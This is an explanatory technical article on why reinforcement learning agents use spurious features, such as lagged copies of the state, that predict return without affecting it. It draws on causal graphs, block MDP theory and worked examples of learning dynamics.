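# Why reinforcement learning agents rely on features that predict return but do not affect it

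## What does it mean for a feature to predict return without affecting it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from rewards. The agent observes its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number that scores the result. Over many repetitions, it shifts towards actions that bring higher total reward. Game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models that use software tools have all been trained this way. The agent learns from correlations between its observations and the rewards that follow. Some of these correlations are accidents of the training environment, so a feature of the observation can accompany high reward throughout training without helping to produce it. An agent that depends on such a feature may fail once the correlation ends, even though the task is the same.

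### The learning problem

A cart runs on a straight track with positions numbered 0 to 10 and a loading bay at position 10. At each step, a controller commands a move left or right. One time in five, the wheels slip and the cart stays where it is. Reaching the bay earns a reward of 1 and ends the run, while every other step earns 0.

The track is a Markov decision process, the standard model of such tasks. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the present state and action alone, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, for instance "always move right". The return from time t, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, is the discounted sum of the rewards that follow:

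Gₜ = rₜ + γ rₜ₊₁ + γ² rₜ₊₂ + …

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. The action-value function Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. With γ = 0.9 and the policy "always move right", the value is about 0.98 at position 9, 0.86 at position 8 and 0.45 at position 3.

A lookup table can hold the values of eleven positions, but camera images of the track come in far too many forms for a table. An agent that works from images therefore needs a function approximator, a parametric model that computes its estimates from observed features. A linear model computes a weighted sum of the features, and training adjusts the weights; a neural network also learns the features. Many agents have two such models, a critic and an actor. The survey *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (2020)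 describes the critic as estimating values and the actor as a parametric policy that selects actions and changes in the direction indicated by the critic's estimates. Either model can come to depend on a misleading feature.

The critic learns from targets. A Monte Carlo target is the return that the agent collected. Once the cart finishes its run, the target for each position it passed is the discounted reward from there on. A bootstrapped target is the next reward plus the discounted current estimate for the next state, r + γV(s'). This lets the critic learn at every step, though partly from its own estimates. Training is on-policy if all the data come from the agent's current policy, and off-policy if some come from elsewhere, such as an older controller of the same cart. SARSA, an on-policy algorithm, bootstraps from its estimate for the action that the policy took next. Q-learning, which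 can use off-policy data, bootstraps from the highest estimate among the next actions.

### Latent state and spurious variable

Suppose the controller receives a camera image that shows the cart and, in one corner, a small panel with a number on it. The cart's position is the latent state, s. Together with the agent's actions, it determines the rewards and the cart's future positions. The number on the panel is a spurious variable, η (eta), which affects neither the position nor the reward. The state is called "latent" because the agent does not receive s as a separate, labelled quantity. It receives the whole image, x, and must work out what matters.

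Du, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2019) formalized this situation as a block Markov decision process, or block MDP, in *Provably efficient RL with Rich Observations via Latent State Decoding*. A small set of latent states evolves with probabilities p(s' | s, a), and each state emits observations with probabilities q(x | s). The defining assumption is that each observation can come from only one latent state, so the observations fall into separate blocks, one for each state. All images with the cart at position 8 form one block, whatever the panel shows. A perfect decoding function from observation to state therefore exists, although the agent has to learn it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses this definition, requiring that transitions and rewards depend on the observation only through the decoded state.

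Du and colleagues studied exploration in a single environment. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) extended the model to a family of environments that share latent states, dynamics and rewards but differ in how they turn states into observations. It moved the randomness of the observation into a separate variable η, so that environment e produces x = q_e(s, η). An observation must decode to the same state wherever it appears in the family, so the same image cannot stand for position 8 in one environment and position 3 in another.

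In the strict version of this model the environment draws η afresh at every step, as if the panel showed random digits. Real nuisance variables have a history, since shadows move and clocks advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore also defined a relaxed block MDP, in which

p(s', η' | s, η, a) = p(s' | s, a) · p_e(η' | s, η)

The left-hand side is the joint probability of the next position and the next panel number, given everything about the present step. On the right, p(s' | s, a) describes how the cart moves. It contains no η, so the panel cannot affect the cart's motion, and no subscript e, so the mechanics are the same in every environment. The factor p_e(η' | s, η) describes how the panel number changes, which may depend on both the present number and the cart's present position. Only this factor differs between environments. The reward also does not depend on η.

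### How a lagged copy comes to predict return

In *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Oxford, Lyle (2022) points out that spurious variables that do not influence the state may still correlate with return closely enough for a function approximator to use them to predict values or select actions. Lyle's example is a copy of the latent state at the previous time step. On the track, this is a panel that shows where the cart was one step ago. The lagged copy satisfies the relaxed equation, with p_e placing all its probability on η' = s, but not the strict version, where η does not depend on anything from earlier steps.

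A causal graph, in which arrows stand for direct influence, shows why the panel number ηₜ correlates with the return. Arrows run from the earlier position sₜ₋₁ and the action aₜ₋₁ to the present position sₜ. From sₜ, arrows run to the reward rₜ and to the next position sₜ₊₁, and so on to all later rewards. Another arrow runs from sₜ₋₁ to ηₜ, but none runs from ηₜ to any position or reward. The panel number and the return therefore share a cause, sₜ₋₁. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes this pattern, called a fork, as one of the three basic building blocks of causal graphs.

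On the track, under the policy "always move right", a panel number of 7 means the cart is now at position 8 with probability 0.8 or, if the wheels slipped, still at 7 with probability 0.2. The expected return is then about 0.84, compared with about 0.50 for a panel number of 3. An approximator given only the panel number could therefore predict the return fairly well. Exact optimal values do not depend on η once s is known, but a learner starts without those values and without knowing which part of the image is s. Something close to a lagged copy also occurs in the Atari benchmark Pong, where the opponent's paddle trails the ball and agents seem to use it to locate the ball, according to *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021).

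Lyle also describes the dynamics of the spurious variables as independent of the return. This fits the example only if it means that η has no causal effect on return and adds no information about it once s is known. Requiring unconditional statistical independence would exclude the lagged copy.

Even that holds only if the controller does not read the panel. If it does, ηₜ influences the action aₜ, and through it where the cart goes and what reward it earns. The arrow from ηₜ to aₜ is part of the agent's policy and can change with training, while the environment's arrows stay fixed. A spurious variable has no effect on return for a given sequence of actions, but an agent that acts on the variable creates an effect that the task did not contain.

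Some variables do not affect the present reward but do affect later ones. In CartPole, a standard test task in which a moving cart balances a pole, Lyle notes that the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires both velocities. The velocities belong in s because they are causal ancestors of the reward, meaning they affect some present or future reward directly or through other variables. On the track, the cart's earlier position is also a causal ancestor of the current reward, but the number on the panel that records it is not.

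In the other case, the rest of the observation is incomplete. Suppose the cart coasts, so its next position depends on its speed, and apart from the panel the image shows only its current position. Subtracting the previous position, shown on the panel, from the current one gives the distance just covered, which provides information about speed that a good controller needs. The previous position is then a legitimate input. A lagged copy is spurious only when the remaining features already reveal the full latent state.

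### Interventions and shifted environments

An intervention sets a variable from outside the system or changes how the system generates it. Deng and colleagues distinguish hard interventions, which fix a variable at a constant, from soft ones, which change its probability distribution and may preserve some of its dependence on other variables. A hard intervention that sets η to 7 is usually written do(η = 7), and its consequences can differ sharply from those of observing η = 7.

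A feature predicts return without affecting it if observing the feature changes the expected return, but setting it while keeping the actions the same does not. In normal operation, the expected return is 0.84 when the panel shows 7. If a technician sets the panel to 7 while the cart is at position 3, the expected return under "always move right", which ignores the panel, is 0.45, the same as for any other number.

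A shifted environment is a test environment with the same latent dynamics and reward as training, but in which the spurious variable behaves differently. The panel might freeze, show random digits or run five steps late. In the equation of the relaxed block MDP, such a shift replaces p_e and leaves p(s' | s, a) unchanged. The image still reveals the cart's position, and the policy that was best before is still best, so a harder task or missing information can't explain an agent's loss of reward there. Lyle restricts the test environments to interventions on spurious variables because an intervention on the latent state, such as fixing the angle of a joint in a simulated robot, changes the dynamics and therefore the value function that the agent is trying to learn.

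### Background noise and landmarks

Much research on irrelevant features concerns a milder case than the lagged copy. In *Provable RL with Exogenous Distractors via Multistep Inverse Dynamics*, Efroni, Misra and colleagues (2021) describe an agent that walks past a pond while ducks, ripples and changing sunlight fill its camera image. In their model, the background starts out independent of the agent's position and follows its own dynamics, with probabilities of the form p(η' | η), so the latent state s no longer affects the spurious variable. The ducks and the agent's position also have no common cause, so under a policy that ignores the ducks, any correlation between ducks and return is a coincidence due to limited data. Efroni and colleagues show that the background can still cause a different problem, because some methods for learning compact states create a separate state for each combination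 of ducks and passers-by, which makes exploration needlessly inefficient.

Whether a lagged copy counts as irrelevant depends on the definition. *Learning Task Informed Abstractions* (2021) assumes that the irrelevant part of the state contains no information about the reward. Ducks satisfy this assumption, but the lagged copy violates it. The paper's training method also pushes reward-correlated information, which would include a lagged copy, out of the component reserved for distractions. *MaDi* (2023) treats a feature as a distraction if altering it leaves the optimal policy and value function unchanged, which covers the copy. The second definition suits the problem better because it depends on what happens when the feature changes, not on what accompanied it in training.

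Correlation with return does not always require an arrow from s to η. In *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019) studied agents that play *Sonic the Hedgehog*, where reward came from moving forward through the level. The agents' networks responded strongly to the score and timer display in the corner of the screen, and an agent that saw only this display still reached the training target of 5,000 points of reward. The timer advances by itself, but in a largely deterministic game, an agent that behaves consistently reaches the same place at about the same time on every run, so the timer roughly indicates its position.

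A landmark predicts return because the environment's designer placed it near the reward. For example, a green sign might stand beside the loading bay in every training layout. The cart does not move the sign, and the sign does not produce the reward. A lagged copy gives slightly outdated information about the agent's own situation at every step, whereas a landmark marks a destination, so an agent that steers by the sign will follow it wherever someone moves it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known case, in which the rewarded coin in the game CoinRun was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

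Designers of training data for language models can create the same kind of association. In *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), an agent learned to answer factual questions with a web search and mathematical ones with a Python interpreter. The factual questions in the training set came with a pair of answer tags, which did not affect whether a search would help. When the experimenters appended the tags to a mathematical question, the agent called the search tool, although the problem required running code.

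## Would a perfect value function use the feature?

If the observation fully reveals the latent state s, a perfect value function ignores the spurious variable η, however closely η follows the return in the training data, because the optimal value depends only on s. On the track, the best achievable expected return from position 8 is 0.86 whether the panel shows 7, 8 or 3. The value of a fixed policy can depend on η if the policy's actions depend on the panel. If the camera gives only a noisy view of the cart, the best possible value estimate may also have to use η.

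### The optimal value depends on the latent state alone

The proof starts from the Bellman optimality equation, which breaks the value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of the best action afterwards. In the relaxed block MDP it reads

Q\*(s, η, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s' | s, a) · p_e(η' | s, η) · max Q\*(s', η', a')

where the sum runs over all next pairs (s', η') and the maximum over next actions a'. Value iteration solves this equation by starting with an estimate Q₀ that is 0 everywhere and applying the right-hand side again and again.

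Q₀ does not depend on η. Suppose the estimate after k rounds, Q_k, does not depend on it either. Then the maximum over next actions is a function of s' only, written V_k(s'), and the next estimate is

r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s' | s, a) · V_k(s') · [Σ p_e(η' | s, η)]

with the outer sum over s' and the inner one over η'. The inner sum adds up the probabilities of all possible next panel numbers, so it equals 1. Nothing that remains contains η. By induction, no estimate in the sequence depends on η. Each round also shrinks the largest distance to Q\* by at least the factor γ, so the estimates converge to Q\*, which therefore does not depend on η.

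On the track, the first round gives a value of 0.8 for moving right at position 9 and 0 for everything else. The second gives 0.944 for moving right at position 9 and 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.576 for moving right at position 8. The calculation never uses the panel number.

Efroni and colleagues proved the result for tasks with a fixed number of steps by working backwards from the last step. Their irrelevant variables, such as the ducks on the pond, evolve independently of the agent. A lagged copy does depend on the agent, but the proof still works because s stays constant while the inner sum runs over η'. The proof requires only that η influence neither the next latent state nor the reward, so it would work even if the next panel number depended on the action or on the cart's new position.

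The same induction works for any fixed policy that ignores η if the maximum over actions is replaced with an average over the policy's actions. *Return-Based Contrastive Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contains a stronger result for such policies. If an abstraction merges only observations with the same rewards and the same transitions between merged groups, then merged observations have the same probability distribution of returns, not just the same average.

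An accurate value estimate must, however, account for a variable that contributes to the reward, even if the agent cannot influence it. If the cart's operator earns a bonus on sunny days, the estimate must include the weather, although the weather has no bearing on whether to move left or right. *Discovering and Removing Exogenous State Variables and Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that when the reward is the sum of a part the agent cannot control and a part it can, the Bellman equation splits in two. One part describes the uncontrollable reward, which is the same under every policy, and any policy that is optimal for the other part is optimal for the whole task. The weather is not a spurious variable here, since it affects the reward, but the example shows that a critic may need information that the actor does not.

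### Which variables to keep

The proof takes the division into s and η as given. For observations made up of separate variables, such as positions, angles and instrument readings, Theorem 1 of Zhang and colleagues derives the division from the causal graph. It assumes that

- each observation reveals exactly one latent state;
- given the present observation, the components of the next one are independent of each other;
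- each environment in the family results from an intervention on a single variable, and that variable is not a causal ancestor of the reward.

Under these conditions, a mapping that keeps all causal ancestors of the reward and nothing else is a model-irrelevance abstraction for every environment in the family. This means it merges two observations only if, for every action, they have the same expected reward and the same probability of leading to each group of merged observations.

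The rewards match because the direct causes of the reward are among its ancestors. The transitions match because anything that influences an ancestor is also an ancestor, so the ancestors' next values depend only on their present values and the action, and the probabilities of the discarded variables again sum to 1. The argument holds in all the environments because they differ only in the discarded variables.

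The second assumption is stronger than the Markov property. Lyle gives the example of two variables that are set by the same coin flip at each step. The process is Markov, but the two variables are not independent. The proof in the previous section does not need this assumption. It matters more for finding the ancestors from data, which is a separate and harder problem.

A perfect value function needs more than the direct causes of the reward. In CartPole, these are the cart's position and the pole's angle, and the rewards stop once the pole tilts too far. When the cart is in the centre and the pole is exactly vertical, the pole could be at rest or turning at 60 degrees per second. If it is turning, it will pass a limit of 12 degrees within about 0.2 seconds unless the cart moves under it. The present reward is the same in both cases, but the returns can be very different.

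An abstraction that kept only position and angle would merge these two moments. It would satisfy the condition on rewards but violate the one on transitions, because the next angle depends on the angular velocity. In the causal graph, one arrow runs from the angular velocity to the next angle, and another from the next angle to the next reward. The cart's velocity likewise affects its next position, which affects the next reward. Tracing the arrows backwards from the reward until no new variables appear gives all four quantities.

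Keeping extra variables does no harm within a single environment. An abstraction that keeps the whole observation satisfies the definition trivially, because it merges nothing. Lyle points out that the set of ancestors is special because it gives the same transition probabilities in every environment. Lyle's counterexample is a variable that is constant in training but changes with a coin flip in a test environment. On the track, this could be a panel that always shows 5 in training but shows 5 or 6 with equal probability in the test. If an abstraction keeps both position and panel, the probability of moving from (7, 5) to (8, 5) is 0.8 in training but 0.4 in the test. If it keeps only position, the probability of moving from 7 to 8 is 0.8 in both.

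### When the policy reads the feature

The value of a fixed policy π is an average over the actions that the policy itself chooses:

V^π(s, η) = Σ π(a | s, η) · Q^π(s, η, a)

If the action probabilities change with η, the value generally changes too. Suppose a partly trained controller moves the cart left whenever the panel shows 9 and right otherwise. When the cart arrives at position 9 from position 8, its panel shows 8, so the controller drives it right, towards the bay. If the wheels slip, the cart stays where it is, the panel changes to 9 and the controller moves it left. Solving the Bellman equations for this policy gives a value at position 9 of 0.90 when the panel shows 8 and 0.56 when it shows 9. The optimal value is 0.98 in both cases.

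The panel now predicts return. A critic that estimates V for this controller from position alone must assign the same value to two situations with different expected returns, so using the panel reduces its error. The theorem about ancestors concerns the environment and considers each action separately, so it omits the arrow that the controller has added from η to the action.

When the panel shows a lagged copy of the cart's position, V depends on the panel but the action values do not. At the next step the panel will show the cart's present position, whatever it shows now. Under this policy, moving right from position 9 is therefore worth 0.90 and moving left is worth 0.56, whichever number is on the panel. A critic that estimates Q can ignore the panel in training, and a controller that picks the higher-valued action will move right in both cases and stop using the panel. If the panel were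 frozen, its next number would depend on its present one, and the action values would generally depend on η as well.

With exact values, a policy's use of the feature does not sustain itself, because repeated improvement leads to the optimal value function, which ignores η. This is not guaranteed for an actor-critic agent with approximate values. Once its actor responds to the panel, its critic can predict return more accurately by using the panel too, and the actor learns from the critic's estimates.

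A policy that uses η can also create new correlations between η and the latent state. In an example by Efroni and colleagues, the latent state is a single bit that starts at 1, and the irrelevant variable is a fair coin that is tossed once and then stays fixed. Action 1 switches the bit to 0, and action 0 leaves it unchanged. If the policy chooses action 1 when the coin shows 1 and action 0 otherwise, the bit after one step is always the opposite of the coin, even though the coin does not directly affect the bit. Suppose we add a reward of 1 for ending with the bit at 1. The policy's undiscounted value at the start is then 0 if the coin shows 1 and 1 if it shows 0, while an optimal policy would earn 1 either way.

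*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* (Efroni, Foster and colleagues, 2022) treats this entanglement as one of the main obstacles to learning which variables matter, because it distorts what an agent can infer from its own data. The paper's algorithm, ExoRL, therefore explores only with policies designed to ignore the irrelevant variables.

Researchers studying agents with memory have reached the same conclusion about critics. In simulation, engineers often give the critic the true state while the policy acts on its past observations. Baisero and Amato (2021), in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability*, showed that a critic given only the state generally has no well-defined value function to learn. Two histories can lead to the same state but to different future actions, for instance if the agent saw a signpost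 in only one of them. Even where the state value is well defined, it is generally a biased estimate of the value given the agent's history.

The remedy is to give the critic whatever the policy reads. Louette, Sánchez Roncero and colleagues proved in *Memory-State Critic for Asymmetric Actor-Critic with Application to Vision-Based Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) that the state and the policy's memory are together enough for the critic. The memory determines the action probabilities. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and observation, which update the memory, and the same argument then applies to the next step. A lagged copy acts as a simple memory of this kind because it records one past state.

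Leaving the policy's memory out of the critic's input can make little difference in practice. Louette and colleagues trained a simulated drone with a camera to catch another drone, using 20 training runs for each type of critic. In an arena with a wall that could hide the target, the critic with access to the policy's memory had only a slight advantage over the one that received the state alone.

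The right abstraction thus depends on its purpose. The causal ancestors of the reward are enough to find the best policy, but evaluating a given policy also requires keeping whatever that policy uses as input. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Deeply-Abstracted States* (Hao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this requirement as π-irrelevance, which allows an abstraction to merge two states only if the policy π assigns each action the same probability in both. An engineer evaluating the faulty controller must therefore keep the panel number.

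### When the view of the state is noisy

The exact-value proof also assumes that each observation reveals s. Otherwise, the task is partially observable and the agent has to work with a belief state, which Baisero and Amato define as the probability distribution over latent states given the agent's past observations and actions. Any observation that narrows this distribution can improve a value estimate, even if it does not affect s.

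The following example is an original calculation. Let s be the strength of the wind at a turbine, measured relative to its average, and let the reward equal s. The wind changes according to

s' = 0.9s + w

where w is random noise with variance 0.19. The discount factor is 0.9. The agent sees a gauge reading o = s + v, where v is measurement noise, also with variance 0.19, and an exact copy c of the previous s. All noise is normally distributed with mean 0 and independent. The agent has no actions to choose and only predicts the return.

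In the long run, the variance of s must satisfy Var(s) = 0.81 Var(s) + 0.19, so it equals 1. The expected reward shrinks by a factor of 0.9 per step and the discount takes off another 0.9, so the true value is

V(s) = s · (1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + …) = s / 0.19 ≈ 5.263s

Estimating the value therefore amounts to estimating s and multiplying by 5.263, which multiplies the mean squared error by 5.263² ≈ 27.70.

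The agent has two sources of information about s. The gauge reading o differs from s by v, and the forecast 0.9c differs from s by w. These errors are independent and have the same variance, so the best estimate of s is the plain average, 0.5o + 0.45c, with an error variance of 0.19 / 2 = 0.095. Multiplying this estimate by 5.263 gives the best value estimate, 2.63o + 2.37c. Its mean squared error is 27.70 × 0.095 ≈ 2.63.

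Without the copy, the best estimate of s is o / 1.19, because o has variance 1.19 and covariance 1 with s. The remaining error variance is 1 − 1/1.19 ≈ 0.160, so the error in the value is about 4.42. The copy reduces the error by about 40%.

These weights result from regression on observed returns, since future noise is independent of both o and c. Temporal-difference learning, which trains on bootstrapped targets, arrives at the same weights. At the next step the copy will equal the present s, and the gauge will show 0.9s on average. The average target is therefore

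s + 0.9 × (2.632 × 0.9s + 2.368s) ≈ 5.263s

which is the true value, so the estimate is already at the point where temporal-difference updates cancel out on average. Here the copy is even more useful than in regression. With o alone, temporal-difference learning settles on 2.63o, with an error of 8.24, because its targets rely on the next noisy reading.

Now suppose c becomes an independent random variable with mean 0 and variance 1, the same variance as before. The old estimate of s is then off by 0.5s − 0.5v − 0.45c. The variance of this error is 0.25 + 0.0475 + 0.2025 = 0.5, so the error in the value is 27.70 × 0.5 = 13.85.

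| Value estimate | Error with exact copy | Error with independent c |
|---|---|---|
| 2.63o + 2.37c | 2.63 | 13.85 |
| 4.42o | 4.42 | 4.42 |
| 4.25o + 0.46c | 3.84 | 4.67 |
| always 0 | 27.70 | 27.70 |

An agent without memory cannot avoid all of the increase from 2.63 to 13.85. Even the best such agent would go from 2.63 to 4.42 when the copy stopped carrying information. The remaining 9.43 comes from continuing to rely on c. In this example, an agent that remembered its last reward could avoid both parts of the increase, because that reward equals the previous s and the change in c does not affect it.

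Zhang and colleagues give a general lower bound on the error when different latent states can produce the same observation. For a finite set of states, the average error of any value estimate is at least

δ · (H − 1) / log N

where δ is the smallest gap between two different state values, N is the number of different values, and H is the entropy of the value given the observation, a measure of the uncertainty that remains. An informative copy lowers H, and with it the bound.

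They also used noise deliberately in an experiment with a simulated cart and pole. They added a variable equal to one component of the true state multiplied by a constant. The constant was 1 in one training environment, 2 in the other, and 3 in the test. They added a little noise to the true component but none to its scaled copy, which gave the agent an incentive to use the copy.

In the wind example, c affects neither the wind nor the reward, before or after the change. Yet 2.63o + 2.37c is the best possible prediction in the training environment, even for an agent with unlimited memory, because older observations add no information once the previous s is known. Any other estimate has a higher expected error there, so training in that environment alone cannot favour a smaller weight on c. Whether c should count as spurious depends on where the agent has to work. If the exact copy is always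 available, the full weight of 2.37 is correct. If the agent meets both environments equally often and cannot tell them apart, the best linear estimate is 4.25o + 0.46c. If c could take arbitrarily large values unrelated to the wind, only a weight of 0 would keep the error of a linear estimate bounded.

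## Why does a learner use the feature when the true state is visible?

When every observation reveals the latent state, the optimal value function ignores the spurious variable, so a learner that uses it has made an avoidable mistake. The learner may do so because its model is too limited to express the true values, or because a penalty on large weights or an early end to training keeps it from reaching them. The state and the spurious variable may also be too closely correlated in the data to tell their effects apart, and the value targets may be wrong for much of training. More data, longer training and a larger model each remove some of these causes but not others.

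### A model that cannot express the true values

An agent walks along a corridor through positions 0, 1, 2 and 3, then leaves and receives a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.5, the four positions have values 0.125, 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The agent sees its position p and a copy c that lags one step behind and starts at 0, so the pairs (p, c) are (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1) and (3, 2).

The values double at each step, so no straight line passes through all of them. The best line that uses position alone has a squared error of 0.036, summed over the four states. With the copy included, the least-squares fit is

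V = 0.125 + 0.083p + 0.292c

and the error falls to 0.010. The copy has 3.5 times the weight of the position, although the position determines the value completely.

The copy helps because p − c is 0 at the start and 1 everywhere else, so a linear model can fit position 0 exactly and fit the best line through the other three positions. If the copy then freezes at 0, the estimate for position 3 drops from 0.958 to 0.375, and the total error rises to 0.436. More data from the same corridor or longer training would not change the weights, because the weights are already optimal for a linear model.

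Suppose a larger model has a separate weight for each position, plus one for the copy. It can fit the true values perfectly without the copy by setting the position weights to the four values and the copy's weight to 0. But position determines the copy's value in this corridor, so many other combinations of weights also fit perfectly. Gradient descent starting from zero weights finds the combination with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gives the copy a weight of 0.417.

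| Model | Error in training | Error with copy frozen at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, position only | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Linear, position and copy | 0.010 | 0.436 |
| One weight per position, and copy | 0 | 0.868 |

The largest model has the lowest error in training and the highest after the change. One training run that starts at position 3, where the copy would be 0, is enough to correct this error. The model must then give the same value to (3, 0) and (3, 2), which forces the copy's weight to 0. Here, capacity removes the dependence only when the training data is also varied.

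### Early stopping and weight penalties

If the noisy gauge in the wind-turbine example is replaced with a perfect one, a linear model can express the true value. The wind strength s and c, an exact copy of its previous value, both have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The true value is still 5.263s, so the correct weights on s and c are (5.263, 0).

With small steps, gradient descent on half the mean squared error closely follows a smooth path called gradient flow:

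dw/dt = −Σ(w − w\*)

Here w holds the two weights, w\* is the correct pair, Σ is the covariance matrix of the features, and t is the learning rate times the number of steps. Σ has 1 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1.9, for changes that move both weights together, and 0.1, for changes that move them in opposite directions. Starting from zero, the solution is

w₁ + w₂ = 5.263 (1 − e^(−1.9t))

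w₁ − w₂ = 5.263 (1 − e^(−0.1t))

Gradient descent thus learns the sum of the two features 19 times as fast as their difference. At t = 2, the weights add up to 5.145 but differ by only 0.954, so the true state has a weight of about 3.05 and the copy about 2.10. The learner already explains about 97% of the variance in the true value, so its training looks nearly complete. Longer training does remove the dependence on the copy, but slowly. The copy's weight peaks at 2.12 around t = 1.6 and does not fall below 0.1 until about t = 33. A higher correlation makes this even slower. At a correlation of 0.99, the sum is learned 199 times as fast as the difference.

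A ridge penalty has a similar effect. It adds λ(w₁² + w₂²) to the mean squared error, and this term is smaller when a large weight is split between two nearly interchangeable features. The penalty multiplies the correct value along each eigenvector by eigenvalue / (eigenvalue + λ). With λ = 0.1, the sum of the weights is multiplied by 1.9 / 2.0 = 0.95 and their difference by 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.5. The weights are then (3.82, 1.18).

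| Learner | Weights on s and c | Error with exact copy | Error with independent c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at t = 2 | 3.05, 2.10 | 0.94 | 9.29 |
| Ridge penalty of 0.1 | 3.82, 1.18 | 0.41 | 3.50 |
| No penalty, fully trained | 5.26, 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training the penalised model for longer makes no difference, because these weights minimise its objective. More data does not help either, unless the engineer lowers the penalty as the dataset grows.

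Choosing a penalty by its test error tends to preserve a model's dependence on a spurious feature. In *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, Bombari and Mondelli (2025) studied regression in which the label depends only on a core feature, such as the boat in a photograph, but a spurious feature, such as the blue background, correlates with the core feature. They measured dependence on the spurious feature by replacing the core feature with an unrelated one and calculating the covariance between the model's output and the original label. Without a penalty, this covariance is zero on average. They proved that, under conditions that include enough data for the number of inputs, the penalty with the lowest test error lies in a range where the covariance is positive and rises with the penalty. An engineer who tunes the penalty on fresh data from the training environment will therefore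 choose a model that depends partly on the background, because the background helps predict the label there.

### Limited data

A finite sample can give the copy some weight even when there is no penalty and training has fully converged. Suppose the turbine agent fits its two weights to n independent Monte Carlo returns. Later changes in the wind give these returns a variance of about 22.4 around the true value. By the standard least-squares formula, the copy's weight has a standard deviation of about √(22.4 / (0.19n)), which is 1.1 for 100 returns and 0.11 for 10,000. The weight is as likely to be negative as positive, and it shrinks towards 0 as n grows.

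Even a small weight on the feature can cause large errors if the feature takes extreme enough values in the test environment. Lyle trained a linear predictor on three variables, the third of which was a noisy copy of the second's previous value. The reward depended only on the first two. The predictor's error grew as Lyle increased the third variable, while a predictor without access to that variable was unaffected.

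Models with more parameters than training examples add a systematic effect. Bombari and Mondelli analysed a random-features model, a network with a fixed random first layer that trains only its output weights. They proved that a very wide model of this kind behaves like linear regression with an effective ridge penalty of

(2d / μ₁²) · (μ̃² / n + λ / p)

where 2d is the number of inputs, n the number of examples, p the number of trained weights and λ the explicit penalty. The constants μ₁ and μ̃ describe the linear and nonlinear parts of the activation function. With λ = 0, the penalty is still positive, because the term with n remains. More data reduces that term, but more width does not. In an experiment with 800 inputs and 2,000 examples, the common activation function tanh gave an effective penalty of about 0.05 and clear dependence on the spurious feature. An almost linear activation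 gave about 0.005 and almost no dependence.

For classifiers, the number of counterexamples can matter more than the total amount of data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, asked why classifiers use a background colour even when the object's shape determines the label perfectly. They found that on standard image datasets, a linear classifier that uses only shape needs larger weights as the number of images grows. They suspect this is because larger samples contain more hard cases.

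If most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, small weights on shape are enough to classify the few exceptions. A classifier that minimises the size of its weights can use colour for the majority and shape for the exceptions, which takes smaller weights than using shape for everything. Nagarajan and colleagues call this a geometric skew. Collecting more images in the same proportions may not remove it, but balancing the two groups does. On the cart's track, the exceptions are the steps on which the wheels slip, because the panel then shows the cart's present position instead of its previous one.

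More data can also lead a learner towards a different unreliable feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) treats learning as compression. A more complex rule takes longer to describe, so it is worth using only if it shortens the description of the data by more than the added length of the rule. With few examples, the learner therefore uses a crude shortcut. With more data, complex features become worth using, but these may be either reliable features or cues that hold only in the training environment. Limited data keeps the learner from relying on such cues. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks adopted features in the same order as an ideal compressor on a partly synthetic benchmark.

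### Why classifiers hold on to a shortcut

In the turbine example, the copy's weight eventually decays exponentially because the model minimises squared error, as critics usually do. Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, which penalises a low probability for the correct label, and agents that learn to imitate recorded actions use the same loss. The gradient of cross-entropy shrinks as the model becomes confident, so early mistakes persist longer.

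Nagarajan and colleagues demonstrated this with a dataset of only four distinct points. The label y is 1 or −1, the first feature always equals y, and the second equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. For p = 0.9, the path of a linear classifier with weights a and b can be worked out exactly. Under the exponential loss, which behaves much like cross-entropy here, gradient flow from zero gives

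a + b = ln(1 + 1.8t)

a − b = ln(1 + 0.2t)

The spurious weight b rises towards ½ ln 9 ≈ 1.10 and never falls. It matters less over time only because a keeps growing, roughly as ln t. The ratio b/a is 0.26 at t = 100 and 0.13 at t = 10,000, so halving the ratio means roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the ratio shrinks at this logarithmic rate in a broader class of tasks, and more slowly when the spurious correlation is stronger.

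They also isolated the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of a set of images and added a spurious feature that agreed with the label in one copy and disagreed in the other. They duplicated the first copy until it was ten times as large. Duplication adds no new points, so a geometric skew cannot explain any difference. The networks trained on the unbalanced set still lost more accuracy when the feature changed at test time than those trained on the balanced set.

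Learning one feature can also slow down learning another. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect. In its analysis, one feature appears in every example of a class and a second appears in only some of them. Once the network classifies the examples by the first feature, they produce little gradient for learning the second. For instance, if a binary classifier gives an example's correct label log-odds of 5, that example contributes less than 1% of the largest possible gradient.

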